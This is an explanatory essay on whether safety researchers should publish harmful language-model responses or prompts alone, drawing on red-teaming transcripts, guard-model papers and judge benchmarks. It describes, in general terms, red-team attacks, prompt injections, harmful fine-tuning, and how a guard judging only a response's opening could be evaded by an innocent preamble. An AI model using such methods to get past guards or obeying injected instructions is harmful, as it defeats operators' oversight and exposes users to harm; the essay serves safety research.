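# Releasing harmful model responses versus releasing harmful prompts alone

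## What do harm datasets contain, and why is publishing the responses disputed?

Companies that build language models train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a fraud. To test how well that training works, researchers collect such requests, give them to models and study the responses. Many then publish the collection, called a harm dataset, so that other groups can repeat the test or build on it.

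Every harm dataset contains prompts, the texts users send to a model. A harmful prompt asks for something a responsible assistant should refuse. Some harm datasets also contain models' responses, or completions. A harmful response either carries out a harmful request or is harmful in itself, as racial abuse is.

Researchers routinely publish harmful prompts but hesitate to publish the responses, because a complete answer to a question about how to hurt someone might contain a method that the question does not. But training software to recognise harmful answers requires examples of them, and if nobody publishes any, each research group must produce its own.

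### The parts of a record

Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, open with a small example that shows why one label per record is too few. A user asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password. One model declines to help anybody enter a network without permission, and offers to help if the network is the user's own. Another model agrees at once and starts a numbered list of steps (the paper omits the steps). Stored in a dataset, the two exchanges would look roughly like this:

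| Part of the record | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | How to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password | The same |
| Response | Declines; offers help with the user's own network | Agrees; begins a list of steps |
| Prompt label | Harmful | Harmful |
| Response label | Safe | Harmful |
| Refusal label | Refusal | No refusal |

The prompt label is the same in both columns because it describes only the request. In the notation of Mishra and colleagues, a prompt $p$ has a label $y_p$, equal to 1 if the prompt is malicious and 0 if it is not, so it can be labeled before any model has run. The response label $y$ belongs to a pair $(p, m)$ of a prompt and a model, and equals 1 if the model's response $r_m$ complies with a malicious intent. It therefore requires a model's response, and the same prompt can have $y = 0$ for one model and $y = 1$ for another. Across seven models,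 the two labels matched on barely half of the pairs.

The refusal label in the last row is an addition to their example. It follows the scheme of WildGuard, a 2024 safety classifier whose makers separately label whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. A harmless response may not be a refusal. For example, a model could answer the Wi-Fi question by suggesting that the user ask the neighbour for the guest password. If a model apologises and then gives the steps anyway, a crude keyword rule would wrongly label the response a refusal.

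The meaning of "harmful" in a prompt label also depends on who built the dataset, so pooling labels from several datasets mixes different concepts. Mishra and colleagues took their prompts from four public sources and kept the original labels. In AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, the label marks a harmful instruction. In two of the other sources, it marks a prompt injection, a text that tries to make a model ignore its operator's instructions. An injection can ask for something harmless.

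Guard models and judges both read these records. A guard model is a classifier that checks prompts, responses or both, and flags those that break a safety policy. A guard that sees only the prompt estimates $y_p$, while one that also sees the response can estimate $y$. A judge is a model or rule that scores responses in an experiment, for example to count how many attacks succeeded. The same model can serve as a guard to protect a running system or as a judge in an experiment.

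Harmful responses tend to be rare, so accuracy can be a misleading measure of a guard. If 4 responses in 100 are harmful, a guard that never flags anything is 96% accurate but catches none of them. Researchers therefore often report AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful cases that the guard flags. The curve shows how precision changes with recall as the guard becomes more or less strict. AUPRC runs from 0 to 1, and a random classifier scores about the share of harmful cases, which is 0.04 in this example.

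### Prompts alone, safe answers, harmful answers

"Releasing a harm dataset" can mean publishing harmful prompts alone, with safe answers, or with harmful answers. Arguments about release go wrong when people switch between these meanings. The best overview of these datasets is *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of 144 open safety datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024.

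Prompt-only datasets contain harmful prompts without harmful responses, and they can take very little work to make. The smallest dataset in the review, ControversialInstructions, consists of 40 prompts that its creators wrote themselves to see whether a model would produce hate speech. For HarmfulQ, researchers had GPT-3.5 write 200 harmful questions.

Prompts alone are enough for a test, since the model being tested supplies the responses. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes an industrial-scale test of this kind, run by the benchmarking nonprofit MLCommons. It has a set of practice prompts and a hidden set, presumably kept hidden so that developers cannot train on the test. A chatbot receives a prompt from one of 12 hazard categories and writes a single response. A group of models fine-tuned for the purpose then marks the response as violating or nonviolating, and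 people rate a small percentage of responses as a check. The benchmark works without anybody publishing a harmful response, although the evaluator models presumably still had to learn from responses of some kind.

Harmful prompts with safe answers are used mainly for training, because they show a model how to reply well to a bad request. SafetyInstructions, by Bianchi and colleagues, and WildJailbreak, by Jiang and colleagues, are examples. Such datasets are scarce. Röttger and colleagues find only six datasets (4.2%) made up of positive interactions for model training, and one of these, EmpatheticDialogues, is more about sympathetic conversation than dangerous requests. Although these datasets contain responses, they don't prove that publishing responses does no harm, because a dangerous request followed by a polite refusal gives an attacker little beyond the request itself.

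The dispute is about publishing harmful prompts together with harmful answers. These usually appear in a response-labelled dataset, a published set of prompt-response pairs in which each response is labelled safe or harmful. Examples include BeaverTails, a set of question-answer pairs from 2023, and the response portion of WildGuardMix, the data used to build WildGuard. A classifier needs both safe and harmful pairs to learn the difference.

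The frequency of each kind is only partly known. Röttger and colleagues report that researchers built 112 of the 144 datasets (77.8%) for benchmarking or evaluation, for which prompts suffice. By format, 88 consist of chat-style prompts such as open questions and instructions, 24 of multiple-choice questions and 9 of sentence fragments for a model to complete. The figure of 88 overstates the number of harmful-prompt datasets because the review also covers bias and moral values. The breakdown by format has no category for harmful responses, so their share can't be compared with the 4.2% for positive interactions. The counts are also out of date, since 59 of the 144 datasets are from 2024, the last year covered, and a field growing at that rate will have added many more.

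The review also found that 34 of those 59 datasets from 2024 took some or all of their entries from older ones. An author who changes their mind about publishing cannot recall the copies in other people's collections. Licences do little to slow this copying. The very permissive MIT licence covers 58 of the reviewed datasets, 15 have no stated licence, and only 2 have a more restrictive custom one. An author who wants more control can choose a gated release, which requires users to identify themselves or accept terms before they can download the data.

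A great deal of material also never appears in any catalogue. Röttger and colleagues looked at 29 releases of leading models and found that 16 came with quantitative safety results. For 11 of those 16, the developers had used undisclosed data of their own. Large companies have this data whatever outsiders decide to withhold, so a university group without its own data loses the most when nobody shares.

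### Anthropic's transcripts of 2022

In August 2022 one of those companies, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used GitHub to publish 38,961 transcripts of attacks on its own models, including the models' replies. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) describe how they collected the transcripts and give their reasons for and against releasing them. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before somebody else does.

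The attackers were 324 crowdworkers in the United States. Each held an open-ended conversation with an AI assistant and tried to make it say something harmful. At every turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, which doubled the chances of finding a failure and produced training data for a model that scores harmlessness. Most conversations lasted one to four turns. At the end the worker rated the attack from 0 (no success) to 4 (great success). The assistants used models of three sizes, from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, and four degrees of protection, ranging from a plain language model to one that Anthropic had trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless.

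Workers made 38,961 attempts and, by their own ratings, succeeded about 35% of the time. Each record includes the worker's rating, an automatic harmlessness score, and details such as the model's size and the worker's short description of the plan. There is no simple yes-or-no label for the response, so whoever uses the data must decide where to draw the line between harmful and harmless. Raters often disagreed. When three reviewers rated a sample of the transcripts afresh, their agreement with each other and with the original attacker was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when Ganguli and colleagues reduced the ratings to success or failure.

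The attackers' goals matter for judging the risk. In the tagged sample, the most common subjects were discrimination, hate speech, incitement to violence, non-violent misconduct such as lying and cheating, and bullying. Some attackers asked for dangerous technical help, but Ganguli and colleagues concede that it is unclear how to evaluate the answers without knowledge of weapons or chemistry. A large part of the collection is therefore harmful as text, and experts did not assess the part that might work as instructions.

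The appendix gives five reasons for release. The authors thought open publication of red-teaming results was a good norm to reinforce because it lets others learn about failures faster. The data could also be used to build safety classifiers, study how vulnerability changes with model size, automate red teaming and map how people attack models. The Bot Adversarial Dialogues dataset, with some 5,000 conversations, set a precedent, as researchers had used it widely without apparent regret. The new dataset was an order of magnitude larger, covered more capable models and had annotations that made it easy to search.

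The fifth reason for the release was the cost of making the dataset. The crowdworkers alone cost at least $60,000, and engineering time and computing raised the total at least tenfold, to more than $600,000. Few academic groups could pay that. Ganguli and colleagues called the release a public good, in keeping with Anthropic's legal form as a public benefit corporation.

That argument was strong in 2022 and has weakened since. The $60,000 works out at about $1.50 per transcript, and the rest of the project was the expensive part. By 2026 Mishra and colleagues could assemble 41,944 prompt-response pairs by running existing prompts through seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain, and using another model for most of the labelling. Their dataset contains single questions instead of long human attacks, which are arguably more interesting data. Still, producing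 harmful responses in bulk no longer takes a company's budget, which makes publishing them both less valuable and less dangerous.

There are also five reasons against release. People can use the data to "explicitly train harmful agents". Journalists or critics could pick out the nastiest examples and embarrass the company. The offensive content itself could harm readers. The filter for personal information might have missed something. And the transcripts might reveal weaknesses in deployed systems that malicious people could exploit.

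Ganguli and colleagues cited a recent case to support the first of these worries. In June 2022 an independent developer trained and then deployed GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from a notoriously toxic internet forum, and researchers widely condemned it. Ganguli and colleagues saw the case as a sign of how easily one person can build a harmful model from public data. It can also be read as evidence that a developer with that aim didn't need Anthropic's data, since the training material was ordinary forum posts, written by people and open to anyone.

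The ten reasons for and against release depend on different parts of the transcripts. The risks of training a harmful agent and embarrassing the company both depend on the replies. The risk of exposing weaknesses in deployed systems comes mostly from the attacks, which a prompt-only release would also publish. Offensive content and personal details appear in both prompts and replies. Among the benefits, training a classifier for harmful replies requires replies, whereas a catalogue of attack types could be built from the prompts and a record of which attacks worked. Ganguli and colleagues compared releasing whole transcripts with releasing nothing, and did not consider releasing the prompts alone, with or without such a record. Removing the replies from a four-turn conversation, however, may make the remaining prompts hard to follow.

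Anthropic withheld some material. It removed every transcript in which its filter detected an apparent address, telephone number or similar detail, although the model had invented some of these. It also did not release its harmlessness classifier, even though it recommended the dataset for building such classifiers. The misuse it feared most was training models to produce more harmful responses, and its protection against this was a sentence in the documentation saying that people should not use the data that way.

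Ganguli and colleagues reported that before deciding to release the data, they read a sample of it and consulted academic experts and representatives of three companies that had deployed language models. Those consulted thought, on balance, that release would help. Even so, Ganguli and colleagues felt they had decided "in a vacuum" and would have preferred a neutral forum to discuss such questions. They wrote that the field had no shared norms for releasing red-teaming results, and that most organisations had strong incentives to keep theirs private.

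The ten reasons rest on two empirical claims. The first is that some research requires the responses, so a prompt-only release either leaves that work undone or forces every group to generate harmful text again. The second is that the responses help attackers more than the prompts do. The relevant measure is marginal uplift, which is how much a publication adds to a person's ability to do harm beyond what that person could already obtain. Mishra and colleagues defend their release on this ground, arguing that small open-weight models produce such text for anyone who asks and that their corpus adds little. Uplift could come from reading a response and acting on it. It could also come from harmful fine-tuning, which is further training that makes a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests. Responses can serve that purpose even if they contain no accurate instructions.

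## Do guard models need harmful responses to learn from?

Ganguli and colleagues hoped that outsiders would use Anthropic's transcripts to build safety classifiers. This is the easiest to check of the benefits claimed for publishing harmful responses, because many groups have since built guard models and reported their training data. A guard that screens responses needs harmful responses to train on, but it is less clear that these must be published, since the builders of several good guards generated their own.

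### What each kind of guard has to learn

In Mishra and colleagues' notation, a prompt guard $C_p(p)$ estimates the prompt label $y_p$, and a response guard $C_{pr}(p, r_m)$ estimates the response label $y$. A system with a prompt guard rejects the request when $C_p(p) = 1$, before the model responds. A system with a response guard lets the model respond and then decides whether to deliver the response. Both guards learn from labelled examples, so a prompt guard needs only prompts labelled harmful or harmless.

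Two examples show why a response guard needs more. If every harmful prompt came with a refusal, then $y = 0$ in every row, and a guard that never flags anything would score perfectly in training. If every harmful prompt came with a full answer and every harmless prompt with an ordinary one, then $y = y_p$ in every row, and a guard could score perfectly while ignoring the response. Once deployed, it would block refusals to harmful prompts. To force the guard to use the response, the dataset must include harmful prompts with both refusals and compliances, ideally one of each for the same prompt, so that the label changes while the prompt stays the same. Few people object to publishing the refusals, so the dispute is about the compliances.

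Many guards also learn the refusal label. If someone asks how to kill a Python process (a stuck computer program), a helpful answer is harmless and so is a needless refusal, so a guard that knows only about harm can't tell an overcautious model from a good one. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, shows how one guard can learn all three labels together. His guard, LeanGuard, turns the prompt and response into a single vector $h$, applies a separate linear classifier $W_k$ for each label, and minimises the sum of the three errors:

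$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k} \mathrm{CE}(W_k h,\, y^{(k)})$$

CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty that grows as the classifier assigns less probability to the correct label. A prompt-only dataset supplies labels for only one of the three terms in this sum.

### WildGuardMix

The best-known attempt to supply all three labels is WildGuardMix. Rao, Han and colleagues built it for *WildGuard* (2024) because open guard models lagged far behind OpenAI's GPT-4 at spotting disguised attacks and recognising refusals. The training set has 86,759 items, made up of 48,783 standalone prompts and 37,976 prompt-response pairs.

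The prompts come from four sources. An automated pipeline generated direct requests covering 13 kinds of harm, along with harmless requests that look dangerous or touch on sensitive subjects. A second pipeline rewrote such requests in the style of attacks that real users had tried on chatbots. The rest are messages from real users and entries from older human-written datasets.

Rao and colleagues then had a group of language models write both a refusal and a compliance for each synthetic prompt, the design that the argument above supports. After filtering, they kept 17,821 prompts, including harmless ones, each with one refusal and one compliance, for a total of 35,642 prompt-response pairs. They added 2,334 more pairs after an early version of their classifier did poorly on difficult responses, most of which complied but added caveats and warnings. GPT-4 checked the labels. When human annotators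 reviewed 500 items, their majority vote matched GPT-4 on 95% of refusal labels and 92% of prompt labels, but on only 82% of response-harm labels.

The disputed harmful responses make up only about a tenth of the whole training set. Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) later reused the data to train a guard for the games platform Roblox, in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*. They count 8,368 harmful responses among 37,934 of the dataset's pairs.

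Rao and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, to output the three labels. They report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Test | WildGuard | GPT-4 | Best other open guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal detection, WildGuard's own test | 88.6 | 92.4 | 73.1 |
| Response harm, WildGuard's own test | 75.4 | 77.3 | 76.8 |
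| Response harm, average of four public tests | 82.4 | 82.0 | 80.9 |

WildGuard's large gain is in refusal detection. On response harm, it performed about as well as the leading guards, which already included MD-Judge, another open guard. Response harm may be difficult to detect partly because the labels are inconsistent. Three people labelled each of the 1,725 pairs in WildGuard's own test, and their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was only 0.50 on response harm, compared with 0.72 on refusals.

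WildGuard, used to filter a chatbot's prompts and responses, cut the success rate of disguised attacks from 79.8% to 2.4%, while the share of harmless requests refused rose from zero to 0.4%. Because the filter checked prompts and responses together, we can't tell from this experiment how much of the reduction came from checking responses.

Rao and colleagues removed one source of data at a time and retrained the guard. The largest loss in the public response-harm average, from 82.4 to 76.4, came from removing the older human-written items, which are prompts with no responses. Removing the disguised attacks and their responses lowered the average to 78.6. Removing the direct synthetic requests lowered it to 81.3 and reduced refusal detection on WildGuard's own test by 3.7 points. A guard trained on response harm alone, without the other two tasks, also scored 76.4.

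Prompt labels help a response guard considerably, presumably because judging an answer requires understanding the request. The ablations provide little evidence about the value of the responses, since every version of the guard was still trained on thousands of them. The sources look largely interchangeable on WildGuard's own test, where the score stayed between 73.9 and 76.5 whichever one was missing. None of the runs kept all the prompts and removed the harmful responses, which would have tested their value directly.

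Guard builders still use the data. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) trained a model of only 0.3 billion parameters on WildGuard's training set, adding machine-written labels for the kind of harm and the style of attack. The model averages 82.7 on the four public response tests, about the same as WildGuard, but the two differ widely on individual tests. GLiGuard scores 84.5 to WildGuard's 64.2 on SafeRLHF, a large set of graded answers, and 74.3 to WildGuard's 94.7 on XSTest, which uses harmless prompts that look dangerous. Both guards learned from the same pairs, so the differences must come from the design, the extra labels or the scoring. If each guard had been trained on its own private data, nobody could rule out the data as the cause.

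### The same cases with and without the response

Mishra and colleagues come closer to isolating the response's contribution because they tested guards on the same cases with and without the response. Of their 41,944 pairs, 1,535 (3.66%) contain a harmful response. The rate ranges from 1.5% for the larger of two Qwen models to 6.2% for the largest Gemma model.

The prompt and response labels match on 50.46% of pairs, for a Cohen's kappa of only 0.06, where 0 means no better than chance. This low agreement overstates the gap between dangerous requests and dangerous answers, because much of the disagreement comes from the two labels using different definitions. By the paper's counts, 2,658 of the 3,178 malicious prompts came from the two sources that label prompt injections, and a model that follows a harmless injection has written nothing harmful.

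A more robust finding depends only on the response labels. Of the 6,000 prompts, 509 drew a harmful response from at least one model. Exactly one model failed on 159 of them, and all seven failed on only 18. To catch every harmful response, a prompt guard without information about which model will answer would have to flag all 509 prompts, or about 3,560 interactions, some 57% of which were safe. Better training on prompts can't remove that error, because it comes from differences between the models. An operator who runs a single model could train a prompt guard on that model's own failures, but would first have to collect and label its responses.

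For the main experiment, Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned five classifiers on prompts with full responses and tested them on 6,998 new pairs. A DeBERTa model and Prompt-Guard-2 originally detected malicious prompts, while WildGuard and Meta's Llama Guard 3 were already response guards. The fifth, LAYA, is a small decision model. A random classifier would have an AUPRC of about 0.036.

| Fine-tuned classifier | AUPRC, prompt only | AUPRC, prompt and response | Precision, prompt only | Precision, prompt and response |
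|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.444 | 0.683 | 0.465 | 0.644 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.459 | 0.646 | 0.459 | 0.613 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.052 | 0.885 | 0.071 | 0.749 |
| WildGuard | 0.379 | 0.685 | 0.490 | 0.576 |
| LAYA | 0.510 | 0.706 | 0.478 | 0.603 |

Llama Guard 3 improves the most when given the response, from 0.052 to 0.885, but its result is the least representative. Without a response it flags nearly everything, probably because Meta built it to work with both texts, so its 0.052 reflects how badly it handles missing input. Prompts do carry some information, since the other four classifiers reach 0.38 to 0.51 on prompts alone. Adding the response raises their scores by 0.19 to 0.31. More than half of the interactions they would block based on the prompt alone are safe, and with the response that share falls to around 40%.

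Even these smaller gains may be overestimates, because all five classifiers were trained with responses and lost them only at test time. Mishra and colleagues did not train a guard on prompts alone, and they acknowledge that such a guard might do better. The comparison is good evidence that a response guard uses the response, but weaker evidence about how well a guard built for prompts could perform.

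Another limit is that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite labelled both the training set and the test set, so an AUPRC of 0.885 partly measures how well Llama Guard 3 learned to predict Gemini's labels. However, two people who checked 1,050 pairs agreed with those labels on 93% and 95% of them. The test set also contains only about 250 harmful responses, so the best score has a confidence interval of 0.84 to 0.93.

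Fine-tuning raised Llama Guard 3's score with the response in view from 0.252 to 0.885. The training pairs included only about 1,100 harmful responses, estimated from the harmful rate in the training split. That is a modest number for a research group to produce on its own, which matters for the argument about release. However, Llama Guard 3 had already learned from Meta's data, so the result doesn't show that 1,100 examples are enough to build a guard from nothing.

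### How much of a response a guard uses

Mishra and colleagues also cut each test response short, showing the classifiers the first 10%, 20% and so on. With 30% of the response, the classifiers reached about 85–95% of their AUPRC on full responses. Llama Guard 3's AUPRC rose from 0.05 with no response to about 0.78 with 30%. The other four classifiers made most of their improvement with the first 10%.

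The likely explanation is that the response label depends on whether the model complies, which tends to be clear from its first words. A malicious request followed by an agreement to help gives a guard most of the information it needs to label the response, whatever instructions come next. If so, guards learn much less from the dangerous details than one might suppose.

The experiment does not show that authors could publish just the opening of each response, because the classifiers were trained on complete responses and only tested on shortened ones. Nor did anyone try to fool them. Mishra and colleagues point out that a guard that judges by the opening would fail against an attacker who can get a model to start with an innocent preamble or delay the harmful part.

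The result means that people who run chatbots can use a guard to interrupt an answer while the model is still writing it. Mishra and colleagues did not run such a system end to end, but Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, built one called ResponseGuard, which also handles images. It rechecks the answer after every sentence and, Na reports, stops most harmful answers before they finish. Na argues for a simple, fast classifier because the response itself usually contains the evidence of harm, so the guard has little to infer. He trained ResponseGuard on a public corpus of 123,093 samples.

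### Guards built on home-made responses

A critic of publication can accept everything above about whether guard models need harmful responses and still argue that guard builders should make their own.

To train the first Llama Guard, Meta took the prompts from Anthropic's transcripts and left out the replies. It generated new responses with its own LLaMA models, labelled the prompts and responses in house under its own categories, and added examples from its own red teaming, for about 13,000 training examples in all. RylanSchaeffer quotes Meta's account of the training data in *Release of Training Data?*, a question on the guard's Hugging Face page. Rao and colleagues likewise took only the prompts from Anthropic's transcripts for their guard. Both guards are among the most widely used, and both teams used only what a prompt-only version of Anthropic's release would have contained, although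 the replies were free to download.

This suggests that Meta, at least, doesn't depend on other people's harmful responses to build guards. A research group with fewer resources is a better test. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), from the Korean university KAIST and the online bank KakaoBank, set out to build a guard for finance, medicine and law, where jargon can hide a dangerous request. In finance, for example, a "haircut" is a deduction from an asset's value to allow for risk. A general-purpose guard can easily miss that a request for ways to conceal haircuts is a request for help with deception.

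Choi and colleagues collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write harmful prompts around them. For general coverage, they added public prompts from real users and older datasets. One model wrote compliant responses, another wrote refusals, and three models from different companies labelled the results. They kept only the examples where at least two of the three agreed on the exact category. The training set contains 26,903 pairs.

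The guard averaged 78.5 across five public response tests, against 78.8 for WildGuard. On the specialist test that Choi and colleagues made, it scored 92.7 to WildGuard's 77.4. So a university group and a bank could match WildGuard on general material using responses they had generated for the purpose. This is the best evidence that published responses are not needed for training.

The ablation only partly supports the explanation about jargon, though. When Choi and colleagues removed all the specialist data from training, the score on their own test fell by 8 points for prompts, but only from 92.7 to 92.0 for responses. ExpGuard therefore keeps nearly all of its lead over WildGuard in judging specialist responses even with none in its training data. The guard may again be telling compliance from refusal, which takes little knowledge of finance. It may also have learned the style of the responses,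 because the same process generated those used for training and testing.

Other builders mix new and published data. For *X-Guard*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) generated harmful responses to prompts from two public benchmarks, SALAD-Bench and ALERT, and combined them with published sets, including WildGuard's. They translated about 39,000 of the responses into 132 languages to teach a translation model to handle harmful text. The guard was 97.2% accurate on 500 English responses from the same generator, but 70.4% accurate across all 132 languages. Upadhayay and Behzadan trace several of the worst results to mistranslation, which additional harmful responses in English would not fix.

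Anthropic also used synthetic data for its 2025 Constitutional Classifiers, which Zaratiana and colleagues describe as a defence against universal jailbreaks, meaning attack methods that work on many different requests. This example is of limited use to a university group without staff to check the labels or people to spend thousands of hours attacking the finished guard.

#### What the Roblox ablation can and cannot settle

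Nandwana and colleagues ran what sounds like the most relevant experiment. They compared a guard model trained on public and synthetic data with one trained on public data alone. The full training set has 384,233 examples, including 146,846 prompt-response pairs from three published datasets (Aegis, WildGuard and BeaverTails) and 173,831 synthetic pairs generated for Roblox.

| Response test | Public and synthetic data | Public data only |
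|---|---|---|
| Roblox's own test | 79.6 | 20.3 |
| WildGuard responses | 80.6 | 68.3 |
| SafeRLHF | 69.9 | 64.5 |
| Aegis 2.0 responses | 86.0 | 83.8 |
| BeaverTails | 87.3 | 85.3 |

The collapse on Roblox's own test has a lot to do with Roblox's rules. The platform serves children, and its 25 categories include profanity, political figures, requests for donations and attempts to send users to other sites. Public datasets don't treat most of this as harmful, so training on them doesn't teach a guard to flag it. Roblox would still have had to train a guard on its own rules, whatever harmful responses an outside group released.

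The fall on WildGuard's responses is harder to interpret, because something other than a shortage of data seems to have gone wrong in the public-only run. That version's training data included WildGuard's training pairs, yet it scored 68.3 on a test where WildGuard itself, trained on those pairs alone, scores 75.4. It also failed to produce usable output on another benchmark, HarmBench. Nandwana and colleagues also never trained a version on synthetic data alone, so the ablation can't show whether the published pairs were needed.

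### Guards that read a written policy

If differing rules cause so much of the problem, another option is a policy-reading guard, which receives a written list of what the operator forbids along with each case to judge. When the rules change, the operator edits the list instead of collecting new labelled responses.

Roblox's guard partly works this way. During training, Nandwana and colleagues kept each dataset's own categories and definitions, treated each category as a separate task, and included the definitions in the input. They also varied the order of the guard's explanation, verdict and category so that it would not depend on one format. They report good results on datasets outside the guard's training mix, such as 85.7 on HarmBench's responses, and conclude that it can follow unfamiliar rules. GLiGuard also takes label descriptions in its input, although its users choose among tasks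 it has already learned.

Both of these guards use harmful responses, and Roblox's was trained on more than 180,000 of them. A guard that reads policies may, however, remove the need to collect new responses each time someone writes a new policy.

A stronger challenge to training on harmful responses comes from general-purpose models given written instructions. In Rao and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 with a suitable prompt scored 82.0 on public response tests, compared with WildGuard's 82.4, and it was slightly better than WildGuard at response harm and refusals on WildGuard's own test. On Roblox's test, which uses much stranger rules, GPT-4o scored 66.3, while WildGuard scored 15.1 and Llama Guard 3 scored 3.5. Instructions alone therefore brought GPT-4o most of the way to the 79.6 that Roblox's own guard reached with tailored training.

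These results don't prove that the knowledge came from the instructions, because GPT-4 may well have been trained on many harmful responses that OpenAI has not described. But an operator can use such a model as a guard without obtaining any harmful responses, which matters when deciding whether to publish them. Commercial models are, however, expensive to run on every message, and they change without notice, which makes results hard to repeat. Rao and colleagues built WildGuard partly for these reasons. A small guard can run on an operator's own computers, but so far the small guards have all learned from labelled responses.

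### What it costs to keep the responses private

It is probably cheap to generate responses privately but expensive to have people check the labels. Roblox produced its 173,831 synthetic pairs with models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, which can run on one good graphics card. Choi and colleagues call their automated process much cheaper than hiring specialists to write the data. Checking took more human work. Three policy experts labelled each of the 2,872 examples in Roblox's test. Choi and colleagues had bank staff among their co-authors verify the financial part of their test, but lacked the resources to do the same for medicine and law. Publishing responses with carefully checked labels therefore saves other groups that expense, while publishing machine-labelled ones saves them little.

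Comparability is a more serious loss. Nandwana and colleagues complain that guard builders often rely on closed datasets, which makes their results hard to reproduce or compare. The guards above show what happens when a builder tests on its own material. Here are two of them against WildGuard, first on the builder's own responses and then on the average of five public response tests that both papers use:

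| Guard | Own test: guard / WildGuard | Public tests: guard / WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Roblox Guard | 79.6 / 15.1 | 81.9 / 78.7 |
| ExpGuard | 92.7 / 77.4 | 78.5 / 78.8 |

A lead of more than 64 points on a builder's own test shrinks to about 3 on other tests, and a lead of 15 points disappears. The builders weren't being dishonest in the first pair of columns, since each wrote a test for the problem it cared about and then solved that problem. But a reader who saw only those numbers would conclude that the new guards were far better in general. All five tests that correct this impression consist of published prompts and responses, so even builders who can train in private rely on public responses to show that their guards are good.

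A test set needs far fewer responses than a training set. WildGuard's test set has 1,725 pairs, while its training set has about 38,000. The case for publishing a small, well-labelled test set is therefore much stronger than the case for publishing all of a guard model's training data. One drawback of a public test set is that developers can train on it.

Finally, withholding harmful responses makes it harder for outsiders to check a guard model's training data. RylanSchaeffer asked whether Meta would release Llama Guard's training data for a research project, but Rao and colleagues still listed it as unavailable in 2024. Shared data lets people find mistakes that the original builders missed or did not want to look for. For WildGuard's training labels, for instance, GPT-4 and human annotators disagreed on response harm 18% of the time. Any guard trained on those labels may inherit their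 errors, but anyone who agrees to the dataset's terms can read the responses and relabel them.

Shared data also lets outsiders test a developer's explanation of why its guard works. GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and its developers released the 127,465 examples they trained it on. Na used these examples to test whether the reasoning made the guard more accurate, as many people believed, by retraining the same base model once with the reasoning and once with only the labels. Averaged over prompt harm, response harm and refusals, the model scored 81.35 with the reasoning and 81.42 without it, so the reasoning had made the guard slower but no more accurate. Nobody outside Meta could have run the same test on Llama Guard, because Meta did not release its 13,000 training examples.

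## Which other research needs harmful responses, and which can use prompts alone?

Outside guard training, whether research needs harmful responses to be supplied depends largely on whose responses it studies. A study of a new model can use prompts alone, because it needs that model's own responses and has little use for another model's old ones. A study of a judge, a published result or a training method uses responses as part of its material, so someone has to supply them.

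### Work that starts from prompts

The simplest case for using prompts alone is measuring how often a new model refuses, because the test generates the responses, as in the MLCommons test. Even old responses from the same model would be a poor substitute, because its output is partly random and it may not refuse the same request every time. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2, an older open-weight model, 50 undisguised harmful requests. In their main comparison, none of their three judges counted any of these requests as a success. When they collected 100 responses to each request, one judge found at least one harmful response for half of the requests. That 50% figure is unreliable, because some of the 5,000 responses were incoherent or off-topic and nobody had validated the judge. Still, repeating the test on another model requires only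 the 50 prompts.

Teaching a model to refuse takes prompts and safe answers, and a language model can write the safe answers from the prompts. In *HarmMetric Eval*, a benchmark of judges, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used a single query per harmful prompt to generate three kinds of safe answer: a refusal, a warning against the plan and a suggested legal alternative. A developer may well prefer to generate its own safe answers anyway, so that the refusals match its policy and its model's tone.

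Researchers create new test prompts from existing ones. For *PKU-SafeRLHF*, a dataset from Peking University, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) wrote guidelines and example prompts for each of 19 kinds of harm. They then had a language model write new prompts at three levels of severity and add context to the ones that were too short. Two models wrote 77.6% of the dataset's 44,600 prompts. Some attack methods do use responses to revise a prompt, but those responses have to come from the model being attacked.

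### Checking whether a judge is right

Every refusal rate and attack success rate depends on a judge. Testing a judge requires responses whose correct labels are known. Refusals alone would show only how often the judge labels harmless responses as harmful, so the test also needs harmful responses to show how often it misses them.

Yang and colleagues built such a test with more than 3,500 prompt-response pairs. They count a response as harmful only if some part of it is unsafe, addresses the prompt and would actually help with the request. A usable answer wrapped in warnings is still harmful under this definition, while a cheerful promise to help with nothing after it is not. Each prompt comes with 13 texts:

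- one harmful reference answer, which the judges don't score but some of them use for comparison
- four harmful responses, two from models without safety training and two from attacks on safety-trained models
- three safe responses, as described above
- three irrelevant responses, which are harmful answers to other prompts
- two useless responses, one repeating the prompt and one agreeing to help without giving any help

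Eight of the 13 texts are therefore harmful answers to some prompt, including three that a judge should pass. Dropping the four responses labelled harmful would not remove all the dangerous material from a benchmark like this.

The scoring is strict. For each prompt, let $V_h$ be the lowest score the judge gives to any of the four harmful responses, $V_s$ the highest it gives to a safe one, and $V_{iu}$ the highest it gives to an irrelevant or useless one. Over $N$ prompts, the judge's overall score is

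$$\frac{1}{N}\sum \tfrac{1}{2}\, I_1(V_h, V_s)\,\bigl(1 + I_2(V_h, V_{iu})\bigr)$$

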